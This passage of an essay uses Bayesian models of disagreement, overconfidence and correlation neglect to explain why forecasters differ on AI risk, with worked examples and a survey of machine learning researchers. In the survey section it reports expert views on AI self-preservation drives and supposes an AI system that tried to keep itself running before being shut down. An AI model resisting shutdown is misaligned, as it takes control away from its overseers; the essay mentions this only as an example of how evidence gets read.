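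Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, asked what happens if people are slightly unsure of such figures. In their basic case, the truth is either A or B, and two people watch the same endless series of signals, each of which is an *a* or a *b*. Each person has a best guess about how often *a* appears if A is true and how often it appears if B is true, but gives at least a little probability to every other frequency too. If ρ is the share of *a* signals in the long run, a person's beliefs settle at:

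final odds of A = prior odds of A × f(ρ if A) / f(ρ if B)

Here f is the probability density the person initially gave to that frequency. No matter how many signals arrive, they amount to a single observation, the frequency ρ. The likelihood ratio stays finite, so the prior always affects the posterior.

Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should start to suspect their instruments. More of the same evidence can eventually weaken the case because it makes people doubt that the evidence is reliable.

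Suppose one person is almost sure that signals match the truth 76% of the time, and another is almost sure the figure is 74%. Each also gives a tiny probability to the signals being uninformative. If the match rate turns out to be 76%, the first person learns the truth. The second sees a signal frequency that he didn't expect under either possible truth, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to his prior. Each can foresee this, so each is nearly certain that he will learn the truth and the other will not. If their priors were one third and two thirds, their final beliefs will differ by about a third or more, whatever frequency they observe.

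This does not contradict the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, because the two people come to agree about future signals but still disagree about what the signals mean. Similarly, two forecasters could agree on what share of future AI systems will pass a safety test and never agree on whether passing makes a system safe. The result concerns truths that people can only infer from signals, so it would not apply to a catastrophe that everyone could see.

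Acemoglu and colleagues proved only that, for any model in which people know the signal frequencies, some way of adding a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty leaves a substantial disagreement, not that every way does. If both people have exactly the same beliefs about the signals, their disagreement disappears as the uncertainty shrinks. In smoother versions of the model, the outcome depends on how quickly the probabilities a person assigns fall with distance from their best guess.

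Suppose one forecaster expects signals to match the truth 90% of the time and another expects 60%. Both start at 50% on whether A or B is true, and 90% of the signals turn out to be *a*. The first becomes nearly certain of A. The second expected 60% *a* signals if A is true and 40% if B is true, so the result is 30 points from what he expected under A and 50 points from what he expected under B. If the probability he assigns to a result falls with the inverse square of its distance from what he expected, the evidence favors A by (50/30)², or about 2.8 to 1, and he ends up 74% confident in A. Being surer of the 60% figure beforehand would not have changed this. If his probabilities followed a bell curve instead, the ratio would grow without limit as his initial uncertainty shrank, and he would end up agreeing with the first forecaster.

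The slow decline is the more realistic assumption for AI because, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, it arises naturally when people are unsure how far to trust their own model. But it can leave only a small disagreement. If the two people had expected 75% and 70%, and the result had been 75%, they would have ended up about one percentage point apart.

Growing agreement may not last. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the uncertainty is small enough, people's beliefs will come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. In an example like the one with 76% and 74%, they calculated that the expected gap between two people who start at two thirds and one third shrinks at first, then grows toward 56 percentage points, more than the initial 33. Even when each person knew the signal frequencies to about three decimal places, the gap began to grow rapidly after about 30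 observations.

### What AI experts read differently

For these models to explain the disagreement about AI, experts need to differ on second matters that affect what the evidence means. Field looked for such differences in the survey that found many experts unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for six of them were:

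| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI that outdoes the best human scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
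| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups nearly agree that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they are much further apart on whether people could always turn such a system off. A disagreement like this could lead people to interpret the same incident differently. If engineers shut down an AI system that had tried to keep itself running, someone who believes shutdown will always work could count the episode as a success, while someone who doubts that could count it as a warning.

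Field found that these beliefs come in clusters. People who think AIs will be tools without goals also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that humans can always turn the systems off. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. He contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view, whose holders expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. These clusters resemble the last network in the table of structures, where a general outlook shapes both the hypothesis and the meaning of the data. A forecaster with such an outlook could not easily change her mind about just one part of it.

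Field's survey has serious weaknesses as a measure of expert opinion. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the work. The survey also asked for opinions rather than likelihood ratios, so the answers show where experts could read evidence differently, but not that they do.

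Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Skepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who find the risks implausible have little reason to study them.

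Field tested the effect of reading more directly by giving each participant one of four short texts, which took less than five minutes to read. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Participants then rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to establish that the texts had any effect. Field takes this as a sign that the two views are robust. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so he could easily have missed a modest change. A five-minute text is also a weak test of whether reading can overcome years of different experience.

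## How can forecasters who update correctly become overconfident?

Forecasters who still disagree after reading the same evidence often think each other overconfident. In *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, Van den Steen (2011) showed that this can happen even if everyone updates correctly by Bayes' rule. The people in his model start from different priors and tend to overestimate the precision of their estimates. This is overprecision, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish from overestimating one's performance and from overrating oneself relative to others.

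A forecaster in this position can't see the problem herself. If her 90% range for the year in which AI can first run a company is 2032 to 2048, then by definition she thinks there is a 90% chance that the true year falls inside it. Only someone with different beliefs can think the range is too narrow. Van den Steen therefore describes people as *relatively* overconfident, meaning overconfident according to someone else's beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the forecaster's range may be exactly as wide as it should be.

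He derived two mechanisms. One comes from disagreement about where an estimate should be centered, and the other from how people weight their sources. The numerical examples that follow are simplified illustrations, not his own calculations.

### Disagreement about the mean

Suppose two forecasters have bell-shaped beliefs about the year in which AI can first run a company, each with a standard deviation of five years. Hers is centered on 2040 and his on 2045. Her 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of her mean, from 2032 to 2048. That range runs from 2.645 standard deviations below his mean to 0.645 above it, so he gives it a probability of 74%, and she gives his 90% range the same probability. If his belief were centered on 2050, two standard deviations from hers, each would give the other's range a probability of 36%.

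The same point can be made with squared errors. She expects the square of her error to average 25, the variance of her belief. He adds the distance between their means:

error he expects from her estimate = his variance + (distance between the means)²

If the means are five years apart, this is 25 + 25 = 50, so he thinks she claims twice as much precision as she should. If they are ten years apart, it is 25 + 100 = 125, which is five times what she expects.

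If the two forecasters' ranges have different widths, one of them may consider the other underconfident, but they can't both think so. Let her variance be V, his W, and the distance between their means d. He thinks her squared error will exceed her own expectation by W + d² − V, and she thinks his will exceed his own expectation by V + d² − W. These add up to 2d², which is positive whenever the means differ, so on average they consider each other overconfident.

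The same calculation applies to yes-or-no questions, but the result is lopsided for the two medians of 2023. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0. The concerned participant, at 25%, expects a penalty of about 0.19 for her own forecast. The skeptic, at 0.1%, expects her penalty to be only 0.06. He thinks her probability is wrong but too close to 50%, so by this measure he considers her underconfident. She expects his penalty to be 0.25, about 250 times the 0.001 he expects. Accusations of overconfidence therefore come mainly from the concerned side against the skeptical side.

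Date ranges can sometimes show that at least one forecaster is wrong before the outcome is known. Two equally wide 90% ranges stop overlapping once their centers are more than 3.3 standard deviations apart. At most one of them can then contain the true date, so the forecasters' average hit rate is at most 50%, though each claims 90%. Neither has any reason from her own beliefs to think that her range is the one that will miss.

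### Leaning on overrated sources

A forecaster who combines several sources is right to give more weight to those she considers more precise. But she then gives too much weight to sources whose precision she overestimates and too little to those whose precision she underestimates. This weighting can make her overconfident even if she doesn't overrate her sources in general. Van den Steen calls the intuition "slightly ironic", since the overconfidence comes from trying to update optimally.

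A forecaster might receive two independent reports on the same quantity, each with a true precision of 1, and believe that one has a precision of 1.5 and the other 0.5. She is right about their average precision. She has no other information, so she gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

variance she expects = 1/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

actual variance = 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 1 = 0.625

Her range is too narrow, and what she calls a 90% interval contains the truth about 86% of the time.

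If her employer then makes her weight the two reports equally, her estimate becomes more accurate, with an actual variance of 0.5. But her beliefs about the reports imply that the variance has risen to 0.25 × (1/1.5 + 1/0.5), or 0.67, so her 90% interval now contains the truth about 94% of the time. She is now underconfident, although the same mistaken beliefs about the sources made her overconfident when she chose the weights herself.

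A test for overprecision could miss this kind of overconfidence. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), a paper on measuring errors in updating, counts a person as overprecise if the variance of their posterior is smaller than a Bayesian's would be. The paper applies this test to beliefs about a proportion, but the same test would find no overprecision in the forecaster with the two reports, because she expects a variance of 0.5 and so would a Bayesian who knew the true precisions. Her estimate is worse than that Bayesian's, so a range of the same width is too narrow for it. Checking how often her ranges contain the truth would reveal the problem.

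The calculation extends to any number of sources. Let each have a true precision of 1, and let the forecaster's beliefs about their precisions, p₁ to pₙ, average 1 with variance v. She weights each source by its share of the total, so:

variance she expects = 1/Σp

actual variance = Σp²/(Σp)²

actual variance ÷ variance she expects = Σp²/Σp

With one source, this ratio is p. Some forecasters overrate the source and others underrate it, so the ratio averages 1 across them, and the source gets all the weight either way. With many sources, Σp² is close to n(1 + v) and Σp is close to n, so the ratio approaches 1 + v. If a forecaster is equally likely to rate each source at 1.5 or 0.5, v is 0.25, and the average ratio rises from 1 with one source to 1.13 with two, 1.19 with four and 1.25 with very many.

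Larger misjudgments make a forecaster more overconfident. If she dismisses three quarters of her sources as worthless and trusts the rest four times too much, her average level of trust is still correct, but v is now 3. With many sources, the actual variance is four times what she expects, and her 90% ranges contain the truth only 59% of the time. A forecaster who relies entirely on theoretical arguments about advanced AI could be making this mistake, as could one who relies entirely on how slowly past technologies changed the world, and each would certainly think the other was making it.

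This can also happen when the sources are not equally good. If their true precisions are t₁ to tₙ, the ratio becomes Σ(p²/t)/Σp, which is never less than Σp/Σt by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A forecaster who is right about the total precision of her evidence is therefore overconfident if she misjudges how it is divided among the sources. If she makes that mistake, she can avoid overconfidence only by underestimating the total. In the example with two reports, cutting both of her ratings by a fifth, to 1.2 and 0.4, would leave the weights unchanged and make her expected variance 0.625, which is correct. This assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Treating reports that copy each other as independent is a separate mistake.

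One could dispute that such a forecaster is rational. A source's precision is part of the likelihood function, which gives the chance of each observation if a claim is true. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* notes that economic models usually assume everyone's prior agrees with the natural likelihood function when a situation has one. Someone who misjudged the precision of a thermometer with a published error rate would be misinformed. An argument about power-seeking AI has no published error rate, so differing priors about its reliability are much easier to defend. A forecaster who treated her own ratings as noisy, and moved them toward the average before using them, would also be less prone to overconfidence.

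There is some evidence that forecasters differ in this way. *Disagreement Is Far* quotes a study of economic forecasters which found that their differences of opinion persisted over time and were widest in recessions. The study attributed these differences to priors or models, because differences in information could not explain them. The essay objects that the study ruled out only differences in recent news. Forecasters might still have different information of a broader kind, which leads them to prefer one model to another. The same doubt applies to AI, where impressions built up over a career can look like a prior to anyone who hasn't had that career.

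Overrating a source can even help a group. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) finds that a more overprecise person reacts more strongly to her own signal, which makes her report noisier but moves the average of many reports closer to the truth. Suppose everyone starts with an estimate of 0 and a precision of 1, the truth is 4, and each person gets an independent signal with a precision of 1. People who know the signal's precision give it half the weight, so their reports average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. People who think its precision is 3 give it three quarters of the weight, so their reports average 3, with a standard deviation of 0.75. But this advantage depends on each person getting a separate signal. AI forecasters mostly read the same reports, and if they all overreact to the same report, averaging their forecasts won't remove that report's error.

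### Does overconfidence grow with evidence?

Van den Steen found that people tend to overestimate their precision more as they get more data. Whether forecasters seem more overconfident to each other depends on what they disagree about. Three simple cases, which go beyond his paper, each give a different answer. In all three, the forecasters see the same signals, each with a precision of 1.

Two forecasters differ only in their prior means, which are two standard deviations apart. Their priors both have a precision of 1, and they agree about what the signals mean and how precise they are. After n signals, each gives the prior a weight of 1/(n + 1), so the gap between their means shrinks to 2/(n + 1). Their standard deviations shrink more slowly, to 1/√(n + 1). Measured in standard deviations, the gap is therefore 2/√(n + 1), which goes to zero, so each comes to see the other's range as reasonable.

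People who have different priors but agree on the likelihoods should expect information to reduce their disagreement. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reports that Kartik, Lee and Suen extended this result from yes-or-no claims to quantities with many possible values. The extension requires that higher signals always favor higher values of the quantity.

**The forecaster misjudges her sources' precisions.** The ratio of actual to expected variance rises with the number of sources, but never goes far above 1 + v. Her estimate still approaches the truth. Her range narrows at the same rate as her typical error, so it stays too narrow by a roughly constant factor. If a second forecaster independently misjudges the same sources, the typical gap between their estimates settles at about √(2v) times the standard deviation each claims, or 0.7 times when v is 0.25.

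**The forecasters disagree about a constant bias.** One forecaster takes the signals at face value, while the other is certain that all of them are too high by an amount b. If they had no other information to begin with, the first uses the average of the signals as an estimate and the second subtracts b from that average, so their estimates stay exactly b apart however many signals arrive. After n signals, both claim a standard deviation of 1/√n. The gap between their estimates is therefore b√n standard deviations, which grows without limit.

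The table below shows the probability that someone with the other beliefs gives to a forecaster's 90% range containing the true value. In the first case, the prior means are two standard deviations apart. In the second, the believed precisions are 1.5 or 0.5. In the third, the disputed bias is half the standard deviation of one signal. In the middle column, the person judging the range knows the true precisions, and the figure is an average.

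| Number of signals | Only prior means differ | Precisions misjudged | Constant bias disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 87% | 78% |
| 15 | 86% | 86% | 39% |
| 99 | 89% | 86% | 0.04% |

After three signals, forecasters who disagree about the bias find each other slightly more reasonable than forecasters with different prior means do. Their ranges stop overlapping at the 44th signal, so at least one of them is wrong, and more signals of the same kind can't show which. By the 99th signal, each thinks the other's range will almost certainly miss the true value.

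Disagreement about whether the evidence is biased is probably the most relevant case for AI. Suppose the skeptic believes that benchmark scores overstate what AI systems can do in practice, because the systems have seen similar questions in training, while the concerned forecaster thinks the scores are about right. A hundred new benchmark results would make both of them surer how well AI performs on benchmarks. They would still disagree just as much about how well it performs at work, and each would think the other had learned too little from the data.

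The gap grows without limit only because both forecasters are certain about the bias. If each allowed for error in their own estimate of the bias, with a standard deviation of s, their ranges would stop narrowing at about the width that uncertainty implies, and the gap would never exceed b/s standard deviations. With b at 0.5 and s at 0.25, the limit is two standard deviations, so each would always give the other's 90% range at least a 36% chance. A little doubt about how to read benchmarks would therefore prevent the worst overconfidence, but the forecasters would need evidence about the bias itself to settle their dispute. Testing the same systems on benchmarks and on real jobs might provide it.

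### Agreeing about the group but not about oneself

A forecaster may accept that forecasters in general are overconfident and still trust her own ranges. Al-Najjar and Uhlig (2026), in *Rational Disagreement*, argue that this can be rational. They start from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take while knowing that most projects run late. They also cite an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo (1999) in which people decided whether to enter a market. Most participants expected to profit themselves, although they correctly predicted that the entrants would lose money as a group.

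In the model, everybody learns the distribution of results from a long record of similar groups, but the record doesn't contain names. Consider two firms, one with an 80% chance of low production costs and the other with a 20% chance. In a record of many such pairs, both firms have low costs 16% of the time, exactly one does 68% of the time, and neither does 16% of the time. Anyone can work out from these figures that each pair contains an 80% firm and a 20% firm. Al-Najjar and Uhlig prove that the same inference works for groups of any size if the members' results are independent. But neither owner can learn from the record which firm is theirs, so both can believe they own the better one without contradicting any data.

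If the owners agree that each is equally likely to have the better firm, a firm enters the market when its entry cost is below about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. If both think they have the better firm, both enter more readily, and their combined profits are lower on average. An economist could infer from the combined profits of many pairs alone that the owners disagreed, without knowing what any of them believed or which were mistaken.

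Al-Najjar and Uhlig conclude that no outside observer can claim to know better than the individuals, even when it is common knowledge that they can't all be right. This conclusion is stronger than Van den Steen's point that overconfidence is relative to someone's beliefs, and it needs stronger assumptions. People must differ substantially in ability, because nobody can rationally believe that she stands out in a group where everyone has the same chances. There must also be no evidence of which people are more able. Forecasters do have personal track records on short-range questions, so one who has repeatedly been wrong can't claim that the record doesn't identify her. Nobody has a track record on questions about the end of the century, so each side can more easily believe that it is the exception.

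The theory doesn't specifically predict optimism. Under it, everyone in a population could think they are worse than the rest, or they could all agree about average results while each expects their own results to vary less than the others'. The theory can't explain why AI forecasters in particular would err toward alarm or complacency.

Forecasters can also rationally think they are better than average for a simpler reason. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, showed that Bayesians can produce the common finding that most people rank themselves above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones. Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled and never make an embarrassing mistake, while the rest have a 50% chance of having made one by now. Three quarters of forecasters then have a clean record, and each of them should think there is a two-thirds chance that they are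 skilled. Most forecasters therefore conclude, without any error in reasoning, that they are probably in the better half.

This can explain only a limited amount of self-praise. Al-Najjar and Uhlig describe Benoît and Dubra's finding that a rational population can seem at most twice as confident as the facts warrant. If half of all forecasters thought they were more likely than not to be in the top fifth, the average probability across the whole population would be more than 25%, even if everyone else put their own chance at zero. The true average is 20%, so at least some forecasters must be making a mistake or have started from priors that don't match the population.

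### Choosing what one overrates

Choosing a single option is a more extreme version of the weighting problem, because the chosen option gets all the weight. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004), agents with differing priors each try to choose the action most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate, so they tend to be too optimistic about the one they choose.

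Suppose a graduate is choosing among career plans that each have a 50% chance of success. Her estimates of those chances are right on average but have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If she picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by an average of about 6 points with two plans to choose from, 8 with three, and 15 with ten. So she can be overoptimistic about the plan she chooses even if her estimate for each plan is unbiased. The effect would be smaller if one plan were far better than the rest, because she would probably choose it whatever errors she made.

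Van den Steen derives several other biases from the same choice. People attribute success to their own decision and failure to outside events, which makes sense if they believed the decision was a good one. They are also disproportionately likely to believe they will do better than others, and they overestimate their control over the outcome and the precision of their estimates.

Selection might affect the estimates of people who work on AI risk, because those who consider the field and find the danger unconvincing mostly work on something else. Suppose equal numbers of graduates put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%, and only those at 10% or more enter the field. The average is 11.5% among all the graduates but 20% among those who enter. A survey of the field would produce the higher number even if no one's opinion had changed since graduation. This selection could explain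 part of the difference that Field found between safety researchers and other experts.

However, the model doesn't imply that people in the field overestimate the danger. In the example, their estimates are above the average of their classmates' estimates, which may all be too low. Selection also affects who builds AI. People who expect AI to be safe and useful are more likely to take jobs building it, so their views will be more favorable, on average, than those of everyone who considered such a job. If selection is a reason to discount safety researchers' estimates, it is also a reason to discount engineers' estimates.

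Selection could either raise or lower the estimates of people who work on AI risk. Van den Steen's agents overrate the chance that their chosen action will succeed. For a safety researcher, success means making AI less dangerous. She enters the field because she thinks the problem is serious and that she can help, so she may overestimate both how serious it is and how much the research will help. The first error would raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the second would lower it. The net effect depends on which belief varies more among potential entrants, and on how much other motives, such as salary or friends in the field, influence their choice.

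Experience in the job may not correct these errors. Lemoine (2025) found that rational Bayesian agents misjudge their own ability on average, and that they become overconfident or underconfident depending on how predictable the consequences of their efforts are. The consequences of AI safety research are hard to predict, and a researcher may never learn whether her work prevented any harm. Researchers could separate the effect of selection from what people learn on the job by asking graduates for their estimates before they choose a career and again some years later, including those who chose other work.

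## Which errors in reasoning add to overconfidence?

Everyone in Van den Steen's model applies Bayes' rule correctly. Real forecasters also make mistakes, and several common ones would leave them more confident than their evidence warrants.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a new finding is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not, and five commentators write about it. A reader who sees all five articles has only one piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2. If she treats the articles as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 2⁵, or 32. Starting from a 25% probability that AI is dangerous, she should end at 40%, but she ends at 91%. If the finding had been equally strong evidence of safety, she should have ended at 14%, but she would have ended at 1%.

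Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, built a theory of political extremism on this mistake, known as correlation neglect. In their model, a person estimates some quantity, such as the health of the national economy, from n experiences. Each experience has an error with a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The person knows how reliable a single experience is but believes that the correlation is only ρᵢ:

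correct precision = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

believed precision = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρᵢ)

Ortoleva and Snowberg give the example of a woman who judges the economy by how many of her neighbors are out of work. If they all lost their jobs when one factory closed, she learns little about the rest of the country by counting more of them.

The table below shows what happens when a reader with no other information assumes that her reports are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

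| Number of reports | Correct precision | Precision she claims | How often her 90% range contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5 | 66% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 20 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 18% |

The correct precision never exceeds 2, so reports after the first few mostly raise her confidence without making her estimate much more accurate. Even if she recognized some of the correlation and put it at 0.1, she would eventually claim five times the correct precision.

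Ortoleva and Snowberg tested their theory on a 2010 survey of more than 3,000 American adults. The survey asked people to estimate current unemployment and inflation, predict both for a year later, and say how confident they were. Ortoleva and Snowberg measured overconfidence as the part of people's confidence that their accuracy did not explain. People who were one standard deviation more overconfident were, on average, 12% to 28% of a standard deviation more extreme in their politics. Older people and those who used more kinds of media tended to be both more overconfident and more extreme.

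This is only indirect evidence of correlation neglect, because the survey did not measure whether people double-counted anything. Ortoleva and Snowberg argue that a Bayesian population could not have produced the pattern, since its opinions should eventually stop spreading out as people learn more. But they assume that Bayesians know how their experiences relate to the truth. People who disagree about whether their evidence is biased can move apart as they see more of it, even if they don't double-count.

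Forecasters of AI risk have many opportunities to double-count evidence because they read each other's work. A forecaster who tells her colleagues "25%" may later hear similar numbers from them and take this as confirmation. Ortoleva and Snowberg show that people who more strongly neglect the correlation between pieces of information also value additional information more and so acquire more of it, which can make the mistake worse. They are also less likely to conclude that their own information is wrong when they meet someone who disagrees.

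A reader can also overcorrect. If the five commentators had each repeated the original experiment and got the same result, treating their articles as one would discard evidence. The right multiplier is between 2 and 32, depending on what each commentator added.

### Misreading contrary evidence

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models confirmatory bias, the tendency to misread evidence as supporting what one already believes. A person starts by giving two answers, A and B, a 50% chance each, and then receives a series of independent signals. Each signal points to the true answer with probability θ. Once she leans toward one answer, she has probability q of misreading each signal against it as a signal for it. She doesn't know she does this, and she applies Bayes' rule to what she thinks she saw.

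If θ is 0.75 and q is 0.5, she multiplies or divides her odds by 3 for each signal. Someone who knew about her bias would give less weight to the signals she reports in favor of her view. When she leans toward A, she perceives support for it with these probabilities:

if A is true: 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875

if B is true: 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

A signal that she perceives as support therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.875/0.625, or 1.4, while a contrary signal that she reads correctly keeps its full ratio of 3. After perceiving three signals for A, she assigns A a probability of 96%, while the observer assigns it 85%. If she then perceives two signals for B, her probability falls to 75% and the observer's falls to 40%, so she still favors A even though her evidence, properly read, favors B.

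The bias can also make a person underconfident. Suppose she perceives two signals for B and then three for A. She gives A a probability of only 75%. The observer gives it 87%, because she was inclined to misread evidence for A during most of that time. Rabin and Schrag prove that the bias produces overconfidence on average, since a person has usually held her current view for most of the time she has been collecting evidence.

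More evidence does not always correct a person who sometimes misreads evidence against her current view as support for it. In a simple model, each signal favors the right answer with probability θ, and she misreads a signal that contradicts her view with probability q. When she leans toward the wrong answer, she perceives support for it with probability (1 − θ) + qθ. If this is more than one half, she tends to become surer of her mistake as signals arrive. With θ at 0.75, that happens once q exceeds one third. If q is 0.5 and she starts undecided, she has a 13% chance of becoming permanently near-certain of the wrong answer. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which says that shared evidence eventually brings people's predictions together, does not apply here because it assumes that people read each observation correctly.

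Confirmation bias is worse when evidence is weak. Rabin and Schrag consider a person who initially gives the wrong answer a 60% probability, receives signals that are right about 55% of the time, and misreads a third of those that contradict her view. She has nearly an 80% chance of never changing her mind. Most current evidence about a catastrophe later this century is probably weak too, so even a mild bias could preserve an early opinion about AI risk.

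The death penalty experiment is part of the psychological evidence for the bias, but sensible people could have produced its results without any bias. Rabin and Schrag consider a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross more direct evidence. Seventy students watched a video of a nine-year-old girl playing in either a wealthy or a poor neighborhood. Those who judged her reading level immediately put it at grade 4.29 on average if they had seen the wealthy neighborhood and 3.90 if they had seen the poor one. The others first watched a second video, the same for both groups, in which she answered questions with mixed success. Their averages were 4.67 and 3.71, a gap more than twice as large.

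In this experiment the researchers created the initial difference in belief, whereas supporters and opponents of the death penalty may always have read evidence differently. The students' beliefs could still have diverged for a sensible reason if the girl's background changed what they thought her answers meant.

Professional experience does not necessarily remove the effect of first impressions. In *First Impression Bias*, Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021) found that equity analysts issued more optimistic earnings forecasts for firms that had done particularly well in the year before the analysts began following them. Poor performance in that year led to pessimistic forecasts, and this effect was larger and lasted longer. Analysts showed this bias even though they regularly see the earnings they tried to predict, feedback that people forecasting the year 2100 don't get.

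### Storing unclear evidence as support

People can make a similar mistake even when they read all the clear evidence correctly. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) models people who use their current beliefs to interpret an unclear signal and then count that interpretation as further evidence for those beliefs.

It is often sensible to interpret ambiguous evidence using what one already knows. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who reads an ambiguous exam answer in light of what he knows about the student. He would be wrong to then treat the resulting grade as new evidence that his opinion of the student was right.

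For example, one forecaster might put the probability that an AI system is dangerous at 60%, and another at 40%. Both then read reports of ten incidents, each equally likely whether or not the system is dangerous, so neither should update. But the first records every incident as a warning, the second records every incident as reassurance, and both give each interpretation a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of their own view. The first ends up at 99.9% and the second at 0.1%.

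Clear evidence would help only if there were enough of it. Suppose half of all reports are unclear, and the clear ones point to the truth 75% of the time. A forecaster with the wrong view who counts unclear reports as support will record 62.5% of all reports as supporting it, the same rate as the person who misread half of all contrary signals. If she ignores unclear reports while she is undecided, she also has the same 13% chance of becoming nearly certain of the wrong answer.

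In a 2015 draft of the paper, Fryer and colleagues found that this habit is optimal for people who have limited memory and care little enough about the future. Remembering "another warning" takes less effort than remembering what happened, but the person can't reinterpret the incident later if she changes her mind. A forecaster could avoid this by keeping a log that describes each incident without classifying it as good or bad news.

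Fryer and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment in which people interpreted research summaries about climate change and the death penalty, and the results were consistent with it. In an experiment on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model of learning with limited memory. Neither result shows that AI forecasters make this error. A study would have to check whether forecasters interpret an unclear summary in light of their beliefs and then count that interpretation as further evidence for those beliefs, because the first step alone is not a mistake.

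### Misjudging how much a prior should matter

A prior can be firm because it is close to 0% or 100%, or because the person holding it is sure it is the right prior. Only the first kind of firmness should affect how far she updates on a yes-or-no question. For example, a positive result from a test that is right 80% of the time should move her from 50% to 80%, but only from 90% to 97%.

For example, someone might think her prior should be either 10% or 40%, with equal probability, which averages 25%. After a positive result from the same test, the 10% prior would become 31% and the 40% prior would become 73%. The result is also more probable under the 40% prior, so she should now give that prior a weight of 63%. The weighted average is 57%, exactly what she would have reached from a single prior of 25%.

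In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) tested whether people follow these rules. They showed 118 people a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count them. A computer then picked a square at random, and participants estimated the probability that it was white. After seeing the result of a test of the square's color that was right 60% or 80% of the time, they gave a new estimate.

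Under Bayes' rule, how far people move should depend on their prior but not on how sure they are of it. The participants did roughly the opposite. They moved by about the same number of percentage points whatever their prior was, although Chan and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. But how sure they were of the prior did affect how far they moved. On average, they moved 8 points too little after a short look at the grid and 12 points too little after a long one. After the long look, 41 of the 118 participants never updated.

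When asked afterwards, 82% of participants agreed that the more confident they were in their initial estimate, the less they should respond to the test. That is good advice for estimating a quantity, such as how many squares are white, but even knowing the exact number doesn't tell anyone the color of the square the computer picked.

Participants were also far too confident in their new estimates. They could earn $3 for coming within three points of the Bayesian answer, and they estimated their chance of having done so. Their average confidence exceeded their success rate by 51 points after a short look and by 73 points after a long one. They seem to have transferred their confidence in the prior to a calculation they did badly. A forecaster who has carefully studied how often past technologies caused disasters could likewise be too confident in her updated estimate for AI. However, every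 participant did the short looks first, so fatigue or practice may explain some of the difference.

Someone who starts at 50% and updates too little ends up too close to 50%, so updating too little doesn't by itself make probabilities too extreme. Overreacting to news doesn't always make people overconfident overall, either. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) found that people who give their priors too little weight can overreact to new information and still hold beliefs that are too moderate on average.

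People can also update too little and unevenly. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 656 students took an IQ test and then received four hints, each 75% reliable, about whether they had scored in the top half. The students revised their beliefs only 35% as much as Bayes' rule required, but good news moved them 15% more than bad news did. Even students who received two good hints and two bad ones, which cancel out, ended up more confident than they began. Students who judged the score of a "robot" came much closer to Bayes' rule. A forecaster whose reputation depends on being right about AI may therefore process evidence less fairly than one with nothing at stake.

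### Expecting to change one's mind

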